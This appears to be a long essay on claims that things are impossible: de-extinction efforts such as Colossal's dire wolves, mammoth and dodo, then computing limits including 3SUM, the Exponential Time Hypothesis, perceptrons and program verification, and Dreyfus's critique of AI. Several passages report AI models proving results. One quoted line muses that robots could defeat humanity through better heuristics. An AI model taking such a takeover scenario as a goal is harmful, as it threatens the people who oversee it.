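The argument from lost DNA is much stronger than McGrath and Solter's argument against cloning. They generalised from the failure of one method, whereas the decay of DNA destroys the information that every method of copying would need. Even a better sequencing machine can't read a sequence that no longer survives in any molecule. Somebody could edit a chicken to look more like a dinosaur, but the result would be an edited relative of the dinosaur rather than a copy.

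### A rat with well-preserved DNA

The argument is less clear-cut for animals that died out recently. Their DNA survives in pieces, and the difficulty is putting the pieces in order. Scientists do this by finding where each piece fits best in the genome of a living relative. They can't place pieces this way if the matching part of the relative's genome is missing or very different.

In *Probing the genomic limits of de-extinction in the Christmas Island rat* (2022), Lin, Duchêne and colleagues tested how much of a genome this method can recover. They chose a species that died out between 1898 and 1908 and is closely related to the brown rat, whose genome is among the best known of any mammal. They sequenced DNA from museum specimens in Oxford, reading each letter more than 60 times on average, then matched the pieces to the genomes of living rats.

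"Probing the genomic limits of de-extinction in the Christmas Island rat" reports that nearly 5% of the extinct rat's genome was still missing when the brown rat's genome was used as the guide. Less than 90% of the sequence was recovered for each of 1,661 genes, and 26 others were missing entirely. The gaps were not random, and genes for immunity and the sense of smell were among the worst affected. Thomas Gilbert of the University of Copenhagen, who led the work, called this a best-case scenario.

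The 5% is the share of the brown rat's genome that no piece of the extinct rat's DNA matched, so it is only a rough measure of what is lost. It may include DNA the extinct rat never had, and it excludes any DNA that only the extinct rat had.

Decay does not explain the whole gap. Lin, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Genomic Limits of De-Extinction*, repeated the matching with the black rat as the guide, and 3.44% was still missing. They then used a computer to cut the living brown rat's genome into short pieces and tried to place them on the black rat's genome. About 4% of the black rat's genome stayed uncovered, even when the pieces had no chemical damage and the simulated sequencing read each letter 110 times. Brown rat pieces placed on the brown rat's own genome covered more than 99% of it.

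Most of the gap therefore comes from differences that built up between the species over about two million years. Decay matters because it leaves pieces of DNA too short to assemble without a guide. Some of the "lost" DNA is probably still in the museum specimens, in pieces that nobody can place. A better method might recover part of it, which would be impossible with a dinosaur.

In 2022 Novak said it was impossible to reassemble the tiny fragments of ancient DNA into a whole genome. Even with the full genetic code, he said, scientists would have to copy the order of the genes and the number of chromosomes from a living relative, and gene order can affect behaviour and other traits. Two years later, a team that included Gilbert studied a 52,000-year-old piece of mammoth skin in which the DNA fragments had hardly moved since the animal died. Fragments that lay close together had mostly come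 from the same chromosome, so the team could sort them into 28 pairs of chromosomes. Novak's claim was therefore too strong, although the team still needed an elephant genome and few specimens are so well preserved.

### What the missing DNA rules out

Gilbert concluded from the rat that nobody will ever make an animal whose genome completely matches that of a lost species, according to a statement from his institute, the Center for Evolutionary Hologenomics (2022). He told AFP (2022) that bringing an animal back in its exact original form was "never going to happen", but that the gaps in the genome hardly matter to someone who only wants a hairy elephant in a zoo.

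This is sound if "exact" is taken literally and no living cells survive. Gilbert went too far when he also told Quanta that the result would be "nothing like what went extinct". Wherever the extinct rat's sequence was missing, an edited brown rat would keep its own, so it could still smell and fight infections, though perhaps not in the same way. The headline of a news story in *Science* (Pennisi, 2022), *Bringing back the woolly mammoth and other extinct creatures may be impossible*, omitted the word "exact".

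George Church, the Harvard geneticist behind the mammoth project, replied that he knew of nobody "who said we have to get a perfect copy of anything". He wants an Asian elephant that can live in the Arctic. Gilbert says people should not expect a mammoth, but doesn't claim that such an elephant is impossible. The two agree about what the technology can do. Church's reply is a fair answer to the rat study, but it doesn't justify editing a few genes and then announcing that the species is back.

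Even if scientists knew every letter, they would face a second obstacle, which is the number of changes needed. In their follow-up study, Lin and colleagues counted about 63 million single-letter differences between the Christmas Island rat and the brown rat, and another five million places where one has extra or missing letters. Some of these are probably errors, but an exact copy would still require tens of millions of changes, and current projects make dozens. This is an engineering problem, though, and the tools are improving. Turner and colleagues describe methods that insert whole genes at once, and researchers have already built complete yeast chromosomes from synthetic DNA.

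Both genes and environment shape an animal. Caplan (2025), in *Should scientists be allowed to bring distant human ancestors back to life?*, points out that a surrogate mother of another species may not provide the same conditions in the womb, and that nobody knows what extinct animals ate as infants or how their parents raised them. He also warns that edited genes may interact with the rest of the genome in unpredictable and possibly dangerous ways.

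These are good reasons to expect an animal that behaves differently from its predecessors or dies young, but weaker reasons to deny that it belongs to the species. Novak answers that California condors survived only because people bred them in captivity, which also changed how they grew up, yet nobody concludes that the real condor is extinct.

### The bucardo

Researchers have come close to an exact copy once, with the bucardo, a wild goat from the Pyrenees. The last bucardo, a female called Celia, died in January 2000, but scientists had already taken skin samples from her and grown living cells from them. They fused these cells with domestic goat eggs whose nuclei had been removed. According to Vincent Lynch, in *Colossal Disinformation* (2026), they made 439 embryos, and one developed to term. That is a somewhat lower rate than Dolly's one in 277. The kid was born in 2003 and died of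 a lung defect after about seven minutes.

Even if the clone had lived, she would not have restored the bucardo, because there was no male for her to breed with. Her mitochondria, structures outside the nucleus that carry a little DNA of their own, also came from the goat egg used to clone her. Novak doesn't think the goat mitochondria matter. He points out that the brown bears on three Alaskan islands have polar bear mitochondria, and biologists still call them brown bears.

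Experts disagree on whether the experiment was a de-extinction. Turner and colleagues call it a partly successful one. Lynch, a biologist at the University at Buffalo and one of Colossal's harshest critics, calls it the world's first de-extinction. Novak says it wasn't one at all, because a species with millions of living cells in a freezer is not really extinct. His position is consistent, but it makes cloning an extinct animal impossible by definition, because cloning requires living cells and he doesn't count a species as extinct while it has them.

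### The dire wolves

Colossal had no living dire wolf cells, so its scientists read DNA from a tooth and an ear bone. They compared it with the grey wolf genome and looked for differences that might explain the dire wolf's size and build. They then edited grey wolf cells with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, and cloned them using domestic dogs as egg donors and surrogate mothers.

The company made 20 edits in 14 genes. By its account, which Lynch quotes, only 15 of the 20 copied variants from the dire wolf. The company had inferred from the ancient DNA that dire wolves were pale, but changes to the pigment genes involved can make grey wolves deaf or blind. It therefore produced the white coat by switching off two other genes, which was known to be safe in grey wolves. The animals have the presumed colour of a dire wolf but not its genes for colour.

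On 1 December 2026 Colossal announced two more pups, Baer and Ghost, bringing the total to five. They are clones of each other, from a different grey wolf donor than the first three. National Geographic's *What a New Litter of ‘Dire Wolves’ Reveals About the Future* (2026) reports that the scientists edited the same genes as before, with slight differences in how they cut some of them. Shapiro wants to know whether the same edits have equally large effects in different wolves. The experiment is useful because a gene's effect depends on the rest of the genome, but editing the same genes again does not bring the animals any closer to being copies of dire wolves.

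Lynch's essay is the most detailed attack on the company's claim. He argues that de-extinction is "almost impossible", but that making modified animals that look and act like extinct ones, which Colossal calls de-extinction, is possible. He objects to using the same word for both. Twenty letters out of nearly 2.5 billion is 0.0000008% of the genome, and he notes that any two people differ by about six million mutations without belonging to different species. He also complains that the company has published no paper on its methods and no genome that outsiders could check.

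Colossal claims that these particular 20 mutations produce the traits that matter, not that any 20 would make a new species, which weakens the comparison with people. Lynch has a better argument against Colossal's claim. He says the company's patent filings count transferring a single gene sequence from an extinct species into a living one as de-extinction. That definition is too loose to be useful, because it would mean the first success came in 2023, when researchers gave mice a gene variant from Neanderthals and Denisovans.

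Ben Lamm, Colossal's chief executive, rejects the criticism. "They are dire wolves," he says in The Straits Times' *US biotech firm announces birth of two more dire wolves* (2026), and what other people call them is "a question about words and taxonomy, not about biology". The same article reports that the two oldest weigh about 60 kilograms, a third more than an average grey wolf and in line with estimates from fossils. Lamm is right that a name changes nothing about the animals, but for the same reason the name is not evidence of what the company has achieved. It has produced five living wolves with 20 edits each. Fossils can confirm that their size matches a dire wolf's, but nobody can check whether they behave like dire wolves, because nobody has ever observed one.

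Davinack and Daniels (2026), in *Reconstructing traits, not restoring lineages*, argue that a species is a continuous line of descent. Dire wolves split from the ancestors of today's wolves about 5.7 million years ago, and an edited grey wolf still descends from grey wolves, however much of its DNA is changed. Even a perfect genome would not restore the broken line, though they treat clones from preserved cells as a harder case. This is a reasonable way to define a species, but it makes de-extinction by editing impossible by definition, so it can't help forecast which animals laboratories will produce.

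### The mammoth and the dodo

In 2021 Colossal also announced that it would bring back the woolly mammoth, with a pregnancy in 2027 and a birth in 2028. In August 2026 Lamm told Kluger (2026), in *The Woolly Mammoth’s Comeback Is Taking Longer Than Expected*, "We are thinking it will be in the early 2030s." He had no firm date but ruled out both 2030 and 2036.

The original dates have not yet passed. But an elephant pregnancy lasts about 22 months, so a calf born by the end of 2028 would have to be in the womb by about February 2027, and the company no longer expects that. The expected birth was seven years away in 2021 and, after five years of work, is now five to nine years away.

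The main reason for the delay is that the task grew. Colossal first expected to edit about 60 genes and now expects to edit about 150 or more. Its scientists have since found genes and genetic switches behind the mammoth's small ears and short tail, among other traits. Its closest result so far is a group of 38 mice with long, shaggy hair, which it announced in March 2025.

The dodo is harder to bring back in some ways. Birds can't be cloned in the usual way because technicians can't reach the egg's nucleus at the stage when they would have to replace it. The plan is to edit the cells that become eggs and sperm in the Nicobar pigeon, a living relative of the dodo, and transplant them into a bird of another species, whose chicks would carry the edits. Very little dodo DNA survives, and it has decayed badly.

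In October 2026 Colossal announced that it was using AI to help bring back the dodo. Kluger (2026), in *AI Is Helping Bring Back the Dodo*, reports that the system learns how regulatory DNA, the stretches that turn genes up or down, shapes the bodies of living birds. It then picks out stretches that may have given the dodo its unusual anatomy. The company hopes to have a dodo in the early 2030s.

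A model trained on living birds could help make a pigeon that looks like a dodo, but it can't restore the dodo's own sequence where no trace of it survives. The model can suggest what probably stood in a gap. However, several sequences may be equally plausible, and there is nothing left to check them against. AlphaFold 2 would have the same trouble without the 170,000 measured structures it was trained on.

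The dodo estimate is too recent to judge, and it will be hard to judge later because the company has not said how many of the dodo's traits the bird must have. In 2033, a sceptic and a supporter could disagree about whether the same pigeon counts as a dodo.

### Verdicts

| Meaning of de-extinction | The claim that it is impossible | The claim that it is done or near |
|---|---|---|
| Exact genetic copy, from living cells | Refuted in 2003, if a few minutes of life are enough | Nobody has produced a copy that survived |
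| Exact genetic copy, from dead remains | Holding so far, and close to certain for dinosaurs | Nobody has come near it |
| Living relative with chosen traits | Refuted by 2025 | True of the dire wolves; the mammoth is late |
| Animal that fills the same role | Refuted, but by ordinary animals | No edited animal has done it |

The strongest claims concern copies of animals that left no living cells. The geneticist Adam Rutherford wrote in March 2025 that there would "never ever ever" be a cloned mammoth, and Why Evolution Is True's *More on the “dire wolf”* (2025) quotes him with approval. The biologist Jerry Coyne, who writes the site, said that Colossal would not bring back the dodo or any other extinct species in our lifetime or our children's.

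Coyne's claim is better supported than Rutherford's. Mammoths died out only about 4,000 years ago, many froze, and scientists can use DNA from one carcass to fill some of the gaps in another's. Someone may one day recover nearly all of the sequence and build it from scratch. Rutherford would need an argument as strong as the one about dinosaurs to justify "never," and the evidence from mammoths doesn't provide it.

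The dire wolves show that the company can make 20 edits in a wolf cell and get a healthy animal from it. This is impressive, but it refutes very little, because hardly any expert had said that editing a few traits into a living relative was impossible, and Gilbert expressly allowed for it.

The ecological claim has the weakest support from Colossal's own work. According to Caplan, the company has boasted of giving dire wolves back their old role in nature. But it keeps the animals on a guarded reserve, and its chief animal officer, Matt James, told National Geographic that the company does not intend to release them. The animals also can't breed yet, because all five are genetically male and the one that looks female, Khaleesi, is infertile. The company has used DNA from two wolves, and James would ideally like DNA from 50 different wolves for a breeding population.

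Supporters of reviving the mammoth hope that herds of cold-resistant elephants would trample the Arctic snow, let cold air into the soil and so slow the thawing of the permafrost. Caplan finds this unpersuasive because it would take too many animals and too much time. His objection, like Pickering's to transatlantic flight, is about cost and scale, so the birth of a single healthy calf would not refute it.

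## Proofs, conjectures and guesses about the limits of computing

The argument from lost DNA is strong because it applies to every method of copying, including methods that nobody has invented. Some impossibility claims about computing are just as general, because mathematicians have proved them. Others are conjectures that computer scientists came to trust after failing for decades to refute them, and several of the best known were refuted in the autumn of 2026. Still others are guesses by people who had proved something narrower, and readers have often mistaken these guesses for proven results.

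### The halting problem

In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing proved a result that textbooks now state in terms of programs: no method can tell, for every program, whether it will stop or run for ever.

If a program H could always determine correctly whether any given program stops on a given input, a programmer could use H to write another program, D. D takes the text of a program and runs H to determine whether that program stops when given its own text as input. If H outputs "stops", D goes into an endless loop. If H outputs "runs for ever", D stops. When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what H predicts, so H is wrong about at least one program.

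The theorem still holds because the proof does not depend on how H works. H could be a quantum computer or a neural network of any size, and the proof would still apply. To apply the theorem to real machines, we only have to assume that a program could imitate, however slowly, anything a machine can do. Nobody has found a physical device that violates this assumption.

Turing proved that no single method can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will stop. We can still know whether a particular program will stop, though people often think he proved otherwise. A program that counts down from ten and quits obviously stops. A checker can also be useful even if it sometimes gives up. Linux, for example, lets users run certain small programs inside its core only after a checker has confirmed that they will end. The checker rejects some harmless programs too, but this means it doesn't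 have to solve the halting problem.

It can still be very hard to tell whether a particular program will stop. A program could search for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and stop if it finds one. While the hypothesis was open, nobody knew whether that program would stop. We now know that it never will, thanks to the AI-found proof that Aaronson (2026) discusses in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*.

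It is also a mistake to treat such theorems as protection for human workers, because a person who follows a procedure with pencil and paper is under the same limits as a computer. Gwern quotes Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer, who wrote that some mathematical problems will always be hard or impossible for computers, so people who work on computationally hard problems "need never fear for lack of work". Plenty of problems will remain unsolved, but the theorems are no reason to think that people will be the ones to solve them.

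### 3SUM and shortest paths

Computer scientists find it extremely difficult to prove that every possible method of solving a problem is slow, so they often assume this about a few well-studied problems and work out what would follow. Two popular assumptions concerned 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths.

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero. A good method is to sort the list and then, for each number, start one pointer at the smallest entry and another at the largest. The lower pointer moves up if the three numbers add up to less than zero, and the upper pointer moves down if they add up to more. The pointers meet after at most n moves, so trying every number takes about n² steps. According to the 3SUM hypothesis, no method can bring the exponent below 2, even slightly.

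The all-pairs shortest paths problem asks for the shortest distance between every two places on a map of n places, given the length of each road. A method from 1962 takes each place in turn as a possible stopover and checks, for every pair, whether going through it shortens the route. With n stopovers and n² pairs, that takes about n³ steps. The hypothesis for this problem was that nobody could get the exponent below 3.

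Researchers had good reasons to trust both. Sixty years of work on shortest paths had made the n³ method faster only by factors that grow more slowly than any power of n. There were also proofs that certain restricted kinds of method can't do better. And in *Subcubic Equivalences Between Path, Matrix, and Triangle Problems*, Vassilevska Williams and Williams showed that either every problem on a long list, including shortest paths, has a method with an exponent below 3 or none does. Earlier failures to find such a method for any problem on the list were therefore also evidence that shortest paths has none.

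That last argument is weaker than it looks, because the equivalences increase the number of failed attempts without making them independent. Everyone may have overlooked the same thing. There were also signs that the problems might be easier than they seemed. 3SUM can be solved with only about n log² n comparisons between sums of the numbers, not counting any other work.

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses in October. It lowered the running-time exponent from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for all-pairs shortest paths (APSP).

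Their method turns both problems into a counting question that we can picture in terms of acquaintances. There are N people on the left, N on the right and a much smaller group of D people in the middle. For each left-right pair on a given list, the task is to count how many people in the middle both members know. Checking the pairs one at a time takes D steps per pair. Fast matrix multiplication finds the counts for all N² pairs at once, in about N² steps, but most of those pairs are not on the list.

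The new method starts from a 1982 matrix multiplication algorithm that repeatedly breaks the calculation into smaller pieces, and it skips every piece that the listed pairs don't need. For a list of N²/√D pairs, it takes about N²/D^0.063 steps, fewer than it would take to write out the full table of answers.

Alman and Vassilevska Williams say they had tried similar approaches with other multiplication formulas and failed. The formula that worked dates from 1981. They had not concluded from their own failure that success was impossible, as the cloning researchers McGrath and Solter had from theirs.

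Claude, Anthropic's AI model, made the discovery. An Anthropic employee had asked an internal version to verify and improve some cryptographic schemes whose security depended on a related problem being hard. Instead, it found a fast algorithm for that problem, in a session of 16 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one) with no human input. Anthropic showed the algorithm to the two researchers in September, and they simplified it, strengthened it and worked out more of its consequences.

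The practical gain is close to nothing. For a billion numbers, n^1.9992 is less than 2% smaller than n². Even that comparison ignores the constant factors (the fixed amount of extra work per step), which Alman and Vassilevska Williams describe as "enormous". The hypotheses ruled out any improvement in the exponent, so even a useless one was enough to refute them. A programmer who took them as a warning not to expect a much faster method would not have been misled so far.

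The damage is larger for theorists, because many results had the form "this problem needs n² steps, assuming the 3SUM hypothesis". Fischer (2026), in *Beyond 3SUM-Hardness for Geometric Problems*, calls such results "vacuous", although the reasoning that connects the problems is still correct. One of these results concerns deciding whether any three of n points in the plane lie on a line. No known method does this with an exponent below 2, but the main reason for thinking that none exists no longer holds.

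*3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) gives a different 3SUM algorithm that takes about five pages to explain. As a by-product, it refutes the matching hypothesis for sums of five, seven or any larger odd count of numbers. Six weeks earlier, Alman and Vassilevska Williams had listed sums of four or more numbers among the problems their technique could not reach.

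### Satisfiability and P versus NP

Alman and Vassilevska Williams also explained why satisfiability, another famous problem, seemed fundamentally different from 3SUM and might need other techniques. It too gave way about three weeks later.

The version called 3-SAT has n switches, each on or off, and a list of conditions such as "switch 4 is on, or switch 7 is off, or switch 9 is on". The question is whether some setting of the switches satisfies every condition. Trying all the settings takes 2^n attempts. Better methods reduce this to about 1.3^n, but the exponent still grows in proportion to n. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is the conjecture that this is true of every possible method.

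In late October, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than that. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that a Claude model found the core of the company's algorithm on 16 October, again with no human input, and that a computer has checked a version of the proof.

Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm differs from trying every setting only when the problem has at least 2^131071 switches or conditions, a number with more than 39,000 digits. On any problem that fits in a computer's memory, the algorithm tries every setting.

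Engineers were building useful programs for satisfiability problems while the hypothesis still stood. As Gwern points out, these programs are routine tools in computer security and planning, and they sometimes handle millions of switches and conditions. As with natural proteins, the cases that come up in practice are seldom the hardest ones. Refuting the hypothesis does not make these programs faster.

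The largest question in the field, P versus NP, is still open. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input size, such as n² or n^5. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check that quickly. Nearly all experts believe that some problems in NP, including 3-SAT, are not in P. The new algorithms don't contradict this. A method that took 2^√n steps, for instance, would refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis but would still need 2^100 steps for 10,000 switches. The new algorithms therefore don't change the implications of the proofs that protein folding is NP-hard.

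Scott Aaronson (2026), a complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that he lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted. He raised it to 96% in November, when Anthropic and OpenAI each proved an algebraic version of P ≠ NP that theorists had regarded as a warm-up since the late 1970s. These changes are small for such dramatic news, but they seem about right, because the refuted hypotheses were much stronger claims than P ≠ NP and could be false even if P ≠ NP is true.

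Even a proof that P and NP differ would be little evidence about how capable machines can become. In a passage that Gwern quotes, Aaronson observes that robots could defeat humanity without solving every NP problem quickly, because they would only need better rules of thumb than ours.

### Multiplying whole numbers

Experts have been wrong twice about the fastest way to multiply. The method children learn multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, which takes about n² steps for two n-digit numbers. *Mathematicians still don't know the fastest way to multiply numbers* (Murtagh, 2026) recounts how, in 1960, a 23-year-old student named Anatoly Karatsuba overturned the ancient belief that no method could be faster. The mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov had just conjectured in a Moscow seminar that n² was the minimum. By Karatsuba's later account, Kolmogorov reasoned that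 people had multiplied for thousands of years and would have found a better method if there were one.

Karatsuba's method saves one multiplication in four. To multiply 23 by 41, the school method uses four products: 2 × 4, 2 × 1, 3 × 4 and 3 × 1. Karatsuba's method computes only 2 × 4 = 8, 3 × 1 = 3 and (2 + 3) × (4 + 1) = 25. Subtracting 8 and 3 from 25 leaves 14, the sum of the other two products, so the answer is 800 + 140 + 3 = 943. For longer numbers, the method splits each number in half and repeats the procedure on the halves, which takes about n^1.585 steps for n-digit numbers. At a thousand digits, that is roughly 57,000 steps instead of a million.

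Later multiplication methods needed fewer steps, and in 2019 David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven got the number down to about n log n. Most experts thought it could go no lower. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated mathematical papers, one of which went lower. Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, calls the new bound "utterly ridiculous". He adds that most of the other astonishing results in the release had at least been thought true, unlike this one.

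The gain is even smaller than for 3SUM. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, gives the new running time as n × (log n)^0.9999999999999, "give or take some 9's", and knows of no direct practical use for it. The table shows how large a problem must be for the new method to take half as many steps as the old one, assuming equal constant factors.

| Problem | Supposed minimum | New bound | Size at which the work halves |
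|---|---|---|---|
| 3SUM | n² | n^1.9992 | About 10^376 numbers |
| All-pairs shortest paths | n³ | n^2.9995 | About 10^602 places |
| Multiplying n-digit numbers | n log n | n × (log n)^0.9999999999999 | An n whose logarithm has some three trillion digits |

The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms.

The same release improved on the fast Fourier transform, the standard method for splitting a signal into its frequencies, which also takes about n log n steps. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) describes a proof OpenAI gave soon afterwards, on 24 November, that the true minimum is about n times the square root of log n for circuits that only add and scale numbers. Experts had correctly believed that some logarithmic factor was unavoidable, but they overestimated it.

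Beliefs about hardness sometimes prove correct. The October release also contained a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which many specialists had doubted and which implies that many problems are NP-hard even to solve approximately. Experts were too hopeful about matrix multiplication. They had long conjectured that the exponent could come down almost to 2, but *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports an OpenAI proof that it can't go below 2.25. All these cases come from problems that AI models managed to settle, so they are a poor sample of the conjectures that theorists hold and can't show how often beliefs about hardness fail.

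Kolmogorov's reason and the reasons for trusting 3SUM are similar to McGrath and Solter's, in that skilled people tried and did not succeed. Attempts in mathematics are easy to repeat and can't fail because of a surgical accident, but their failure still shows only that the method is hard for people to find.

### Perceptrons

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, a book of theorems about a simple kind of neural network. A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the total is above a threshold and 0 if it isn't. A training rule adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong.

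The best-known example of what a perceptron can't do is "exclusive or", or XOR, which should give 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Call the weights w₁ and w₂. The four cases then require:

- Inputs 0 and 0 give 0, so 0 ≤ t.
- Inputs 1 and 0 give 1, so w₁ > t.
- Inputs 0 and 1 give 1, so w₂ > t.
- Inputs 1 and 1 give 0, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ t.

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ is greater than t. This contradicts the last condition, so no weights will work, however long the training lasts.

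One extra layer removes the problem. One unit in this layer detects at least one active input by outputting 1 if x₁ + x₂ is above 0.5. Another detects two active inputs by outputting 1 if x₁ + x₂ is above 1.5. A final unit subtracts the second output from the first and checks whether the result is above 0.5, so it outputs 1 when exactly one input is active and 0 otherwise.

Minsky and Papert knew this. Their 1969 theorems, which still hold, went well beyond XOR. The perceptrons they studied had a fixed set of detectors, each looking at part of a picture, and learned only how to weigh the detectors' outputs. They proved that such a machine can't tell whether a picture has an odd or even number of black dots unless some detector looks at the whole picture. They also proved that to tell whether a shape is in one piece, the machine needs detectors that look at more and more points as the picture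 grows.

Near the end of *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert discussed networks with several trainable layers. They saw no reason to suppose that the perceptron's virtues would carry over to these networks, and their "intuitive judgment" was that the extension was "sterile". They called confirming or rejecting this judgment an important research problem, and allowed that somebody might find a powerful learning theorem for deeper networks.

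Networks with a hidden layer were hard to train. When one gives a wrong answer, it isn't obvious which weights caused the error, and with a sharp threshold a small change to a weight usually has no effect. Researchers replaced the threshold with a smooth curve, which lets a computer work backwards from the output, calculate how much each weight contributes to the error, and adjust them all slightly. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made this method, backpropagation, widely known in 1986. In the 1988 edition of *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert maintained that little of importance had changed since 1969.

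Minsky and Papert guessed wrongly that deep networks, those with many trained layers, would not learn anything interesting. AlphaFold 2 and the systems that now translate better than many professionals are all deep networks. But part of the reasoning behind the guess was right. The perceptron's training rule is certain to find weights that solve a problem if such weights exist, and nobody has found a comparable guarantee for deep networks in general. Minsky and Papert took the lack of a guarantee as evidence for their guess, but in practice, training deep networks usually works well enough without one.

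*Perceptrons* proves a theorem about single-layer perceptrons and offers a separate guess about multilayer ones. People who cite the book as proof that neural networks were a dead end treat the guess as part of the theorem.

### Proving that programs are correct

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), published ten years after *Perceptrons*, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that computer scientists were wasting their time on program verification, the attempt to prove mathematically that a program does what it should. Mathematicians, they argued, come to trust a new proof after colleagues have read it, explained it to one another, simplified it and used it in their own work. They thought proofs about programs were too long and dull for anyone to do this, and that without such a process verification was "bound to fail".

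They also argued that a full description of what a real program should do can be as long and error-prone as the program. Programmers change real programs constantly, they added, and each change could invalidate the proof. They saw success with short textbook algorithms as no sign that verification would ever work on large systems.

Two projects tested the claim about thirty years later. In France, Xavier Leroy led the development of CompCert, a compiler that translates C programs into machine code and comes with a proof that the machine code does what the C program specifies. In 2011 a group at the University of Utah tested CompCert and a range of other C compilers on randomly generated programs and found hundreds of bugs. All the other compilers produced wrong results, but after about six years of processor time the group had found no such errors in the verified parts of CompCert.

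The other project is seL4, the core of an operating system. In 2009 an Australian team proved that its roughly 8,700 lines of C match a precise description of what the system should do. The proof implies that every request to the system eventually finishes, so the halting theorem did not prevent a proof of halting for this program. The proof ran to some 200,000 lines, and the whole effort took about 20 person-years, or about half a working day per line of C.

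So "bound to fail" was false if it meant that nobody would ever verify a real program. De Millo and colleagues also made a milder claim, that verification would not become as central to software as proof is to mathematics. That has held so far. Companies release most software without any proof, which is understandable when verification takes half a day a line.

Their main reason, though, was wrong. Nobody needs to read the proof of seL4 to believe it, because a program called a proof assistant checks every step. People have to trust only the small part of the assistant that does the checking. Mathematics has gone much further in this direction in 2026. The first proof of the Riemann hypothesis took 17.4 million lines in Lean, the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. That is nearly ninety times as many lines as seL4's proof, and hardly anyone will read them. Aaronson says that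 the Lean proofs now accompanying such results certify them well beyond what a journal would normally demand.

One of these checks comes close to program verification. After Alman and Vassilevska Williams wrote their paper, an Anthropic model proved in Lean that 3SUM and shortest paths can be solved within the stated number of steps. Few people would call the algorithm practical software, but an AI can now do the proof-writing that made verification so expensive in 2009.

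The social process that De Millo and colleagues described still exists, but its purpose is now to understand proofs rather than to verify them. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz worked for years towards a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. In messages that Aaronson reproduces in *The Mathocalypse*, she calls OpenAI's proof impossible to read without help from an AI. The proof has a Lean certificate, but she still lacks an understanding of why the conjecture is true. For 3SUM, people are developing that understanding in the traditional way. The central routine took about 18 pages to explain in October, and within weeks other researchers had shortened the explanation to seven.

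They were also right to worry about descriptions. A proof assistant can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement is the one people care about. Szeider therefore read the formal statement that OpenAI's model had proved about 3-SAT, and found that it correctly expressed the intended result, though with a weaker bound than the paper's main theorem. That statement is short, and CompCert had an easy target as well, because the C program is itself the description of what the machine code must do. A hospital's records system has no such description. Somebody would have to write one before any machine could prove that the system meets it, and then keep it up to date.

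## Experts who said machines would not reach a given ability

Minsky and Papert doubted one family of learning machines, but Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher then at MIT, doubted that any digital computer would match ordinary human intelligence. The report he wrote at the RAND Corporation in the summer of 1964 made him his generation's best-known philosophical critic of AI.

### Dreyfus on rules and know-how

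In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), Dreyfus compared AI researchers to alchemists, who distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries failing to turn lead into gold. He thought programs for playing games, solving puzzles, translating and recognising patterns had followed the same course, with early success on simple tasks raising hopes before progress stalled.

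Dreyfus argued that people and programs work differently. One chess player, asked to think aloud, first noticed that his opponent's rook was undefended and only then worked through the possible moves. People consider fewer than a hundred positions before they move, so he can't have found the rook by checking every piece and every defender. Dreyfus concluded that a player takes in the whole board at the edge of attention, "zeroes in" on a promising area and then "counts out" the moves there, while programs could only count out.

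He thought people could also tell what is essential in a problem and use words without first making them exact, and that programs could do neither. For example, whether a chess piece is in "danger" depends on what defends it, who is ahead and who is attacking. Defining those things precisely requires knowing which pieces are in danger, so a program that tries to define everything ends up with circular definitions.

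Everyday problems seemed even harder to Dreyfus. Someone betting on a horse usually considers its age, jockey and past results, but the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just quarrelled with the owner. Dreyfus argued that a program that checked every such possibility would never finish, and one that ignored them would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. He took the idea that there are infinitely many relevant facts from Bar-Hillel.

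In *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), the third edition of his 1972 book, Hubert Dreyfus argued that computers lacked know-how. He drew on his brother Stuart's account of how people acquire skills, in which beginners follow rules but experts see what to do. He saw no more reason to think that experts unconsciously follow the rules they once learned than to think that people who learned to ride a bicycle with training wheels still use invisible ones. He therefore thought it was hopeless to try to write down all of common sense as facts and rules.

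Hubert Dreyfus's claims about the limits of AI changed in strength over the years. In 1965 he wrote that programs could not handle natural language or other everyday activities, and that progress there "must await computers of an entirely different sort", for which he thought the only prototype was the human brain. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he called further significant progress in AI "extremely unlikely". By 1992 he accepted that nobody had proved AI based on facts and rules impossible, but he saw no reason to think it would ever produce general intelligence.

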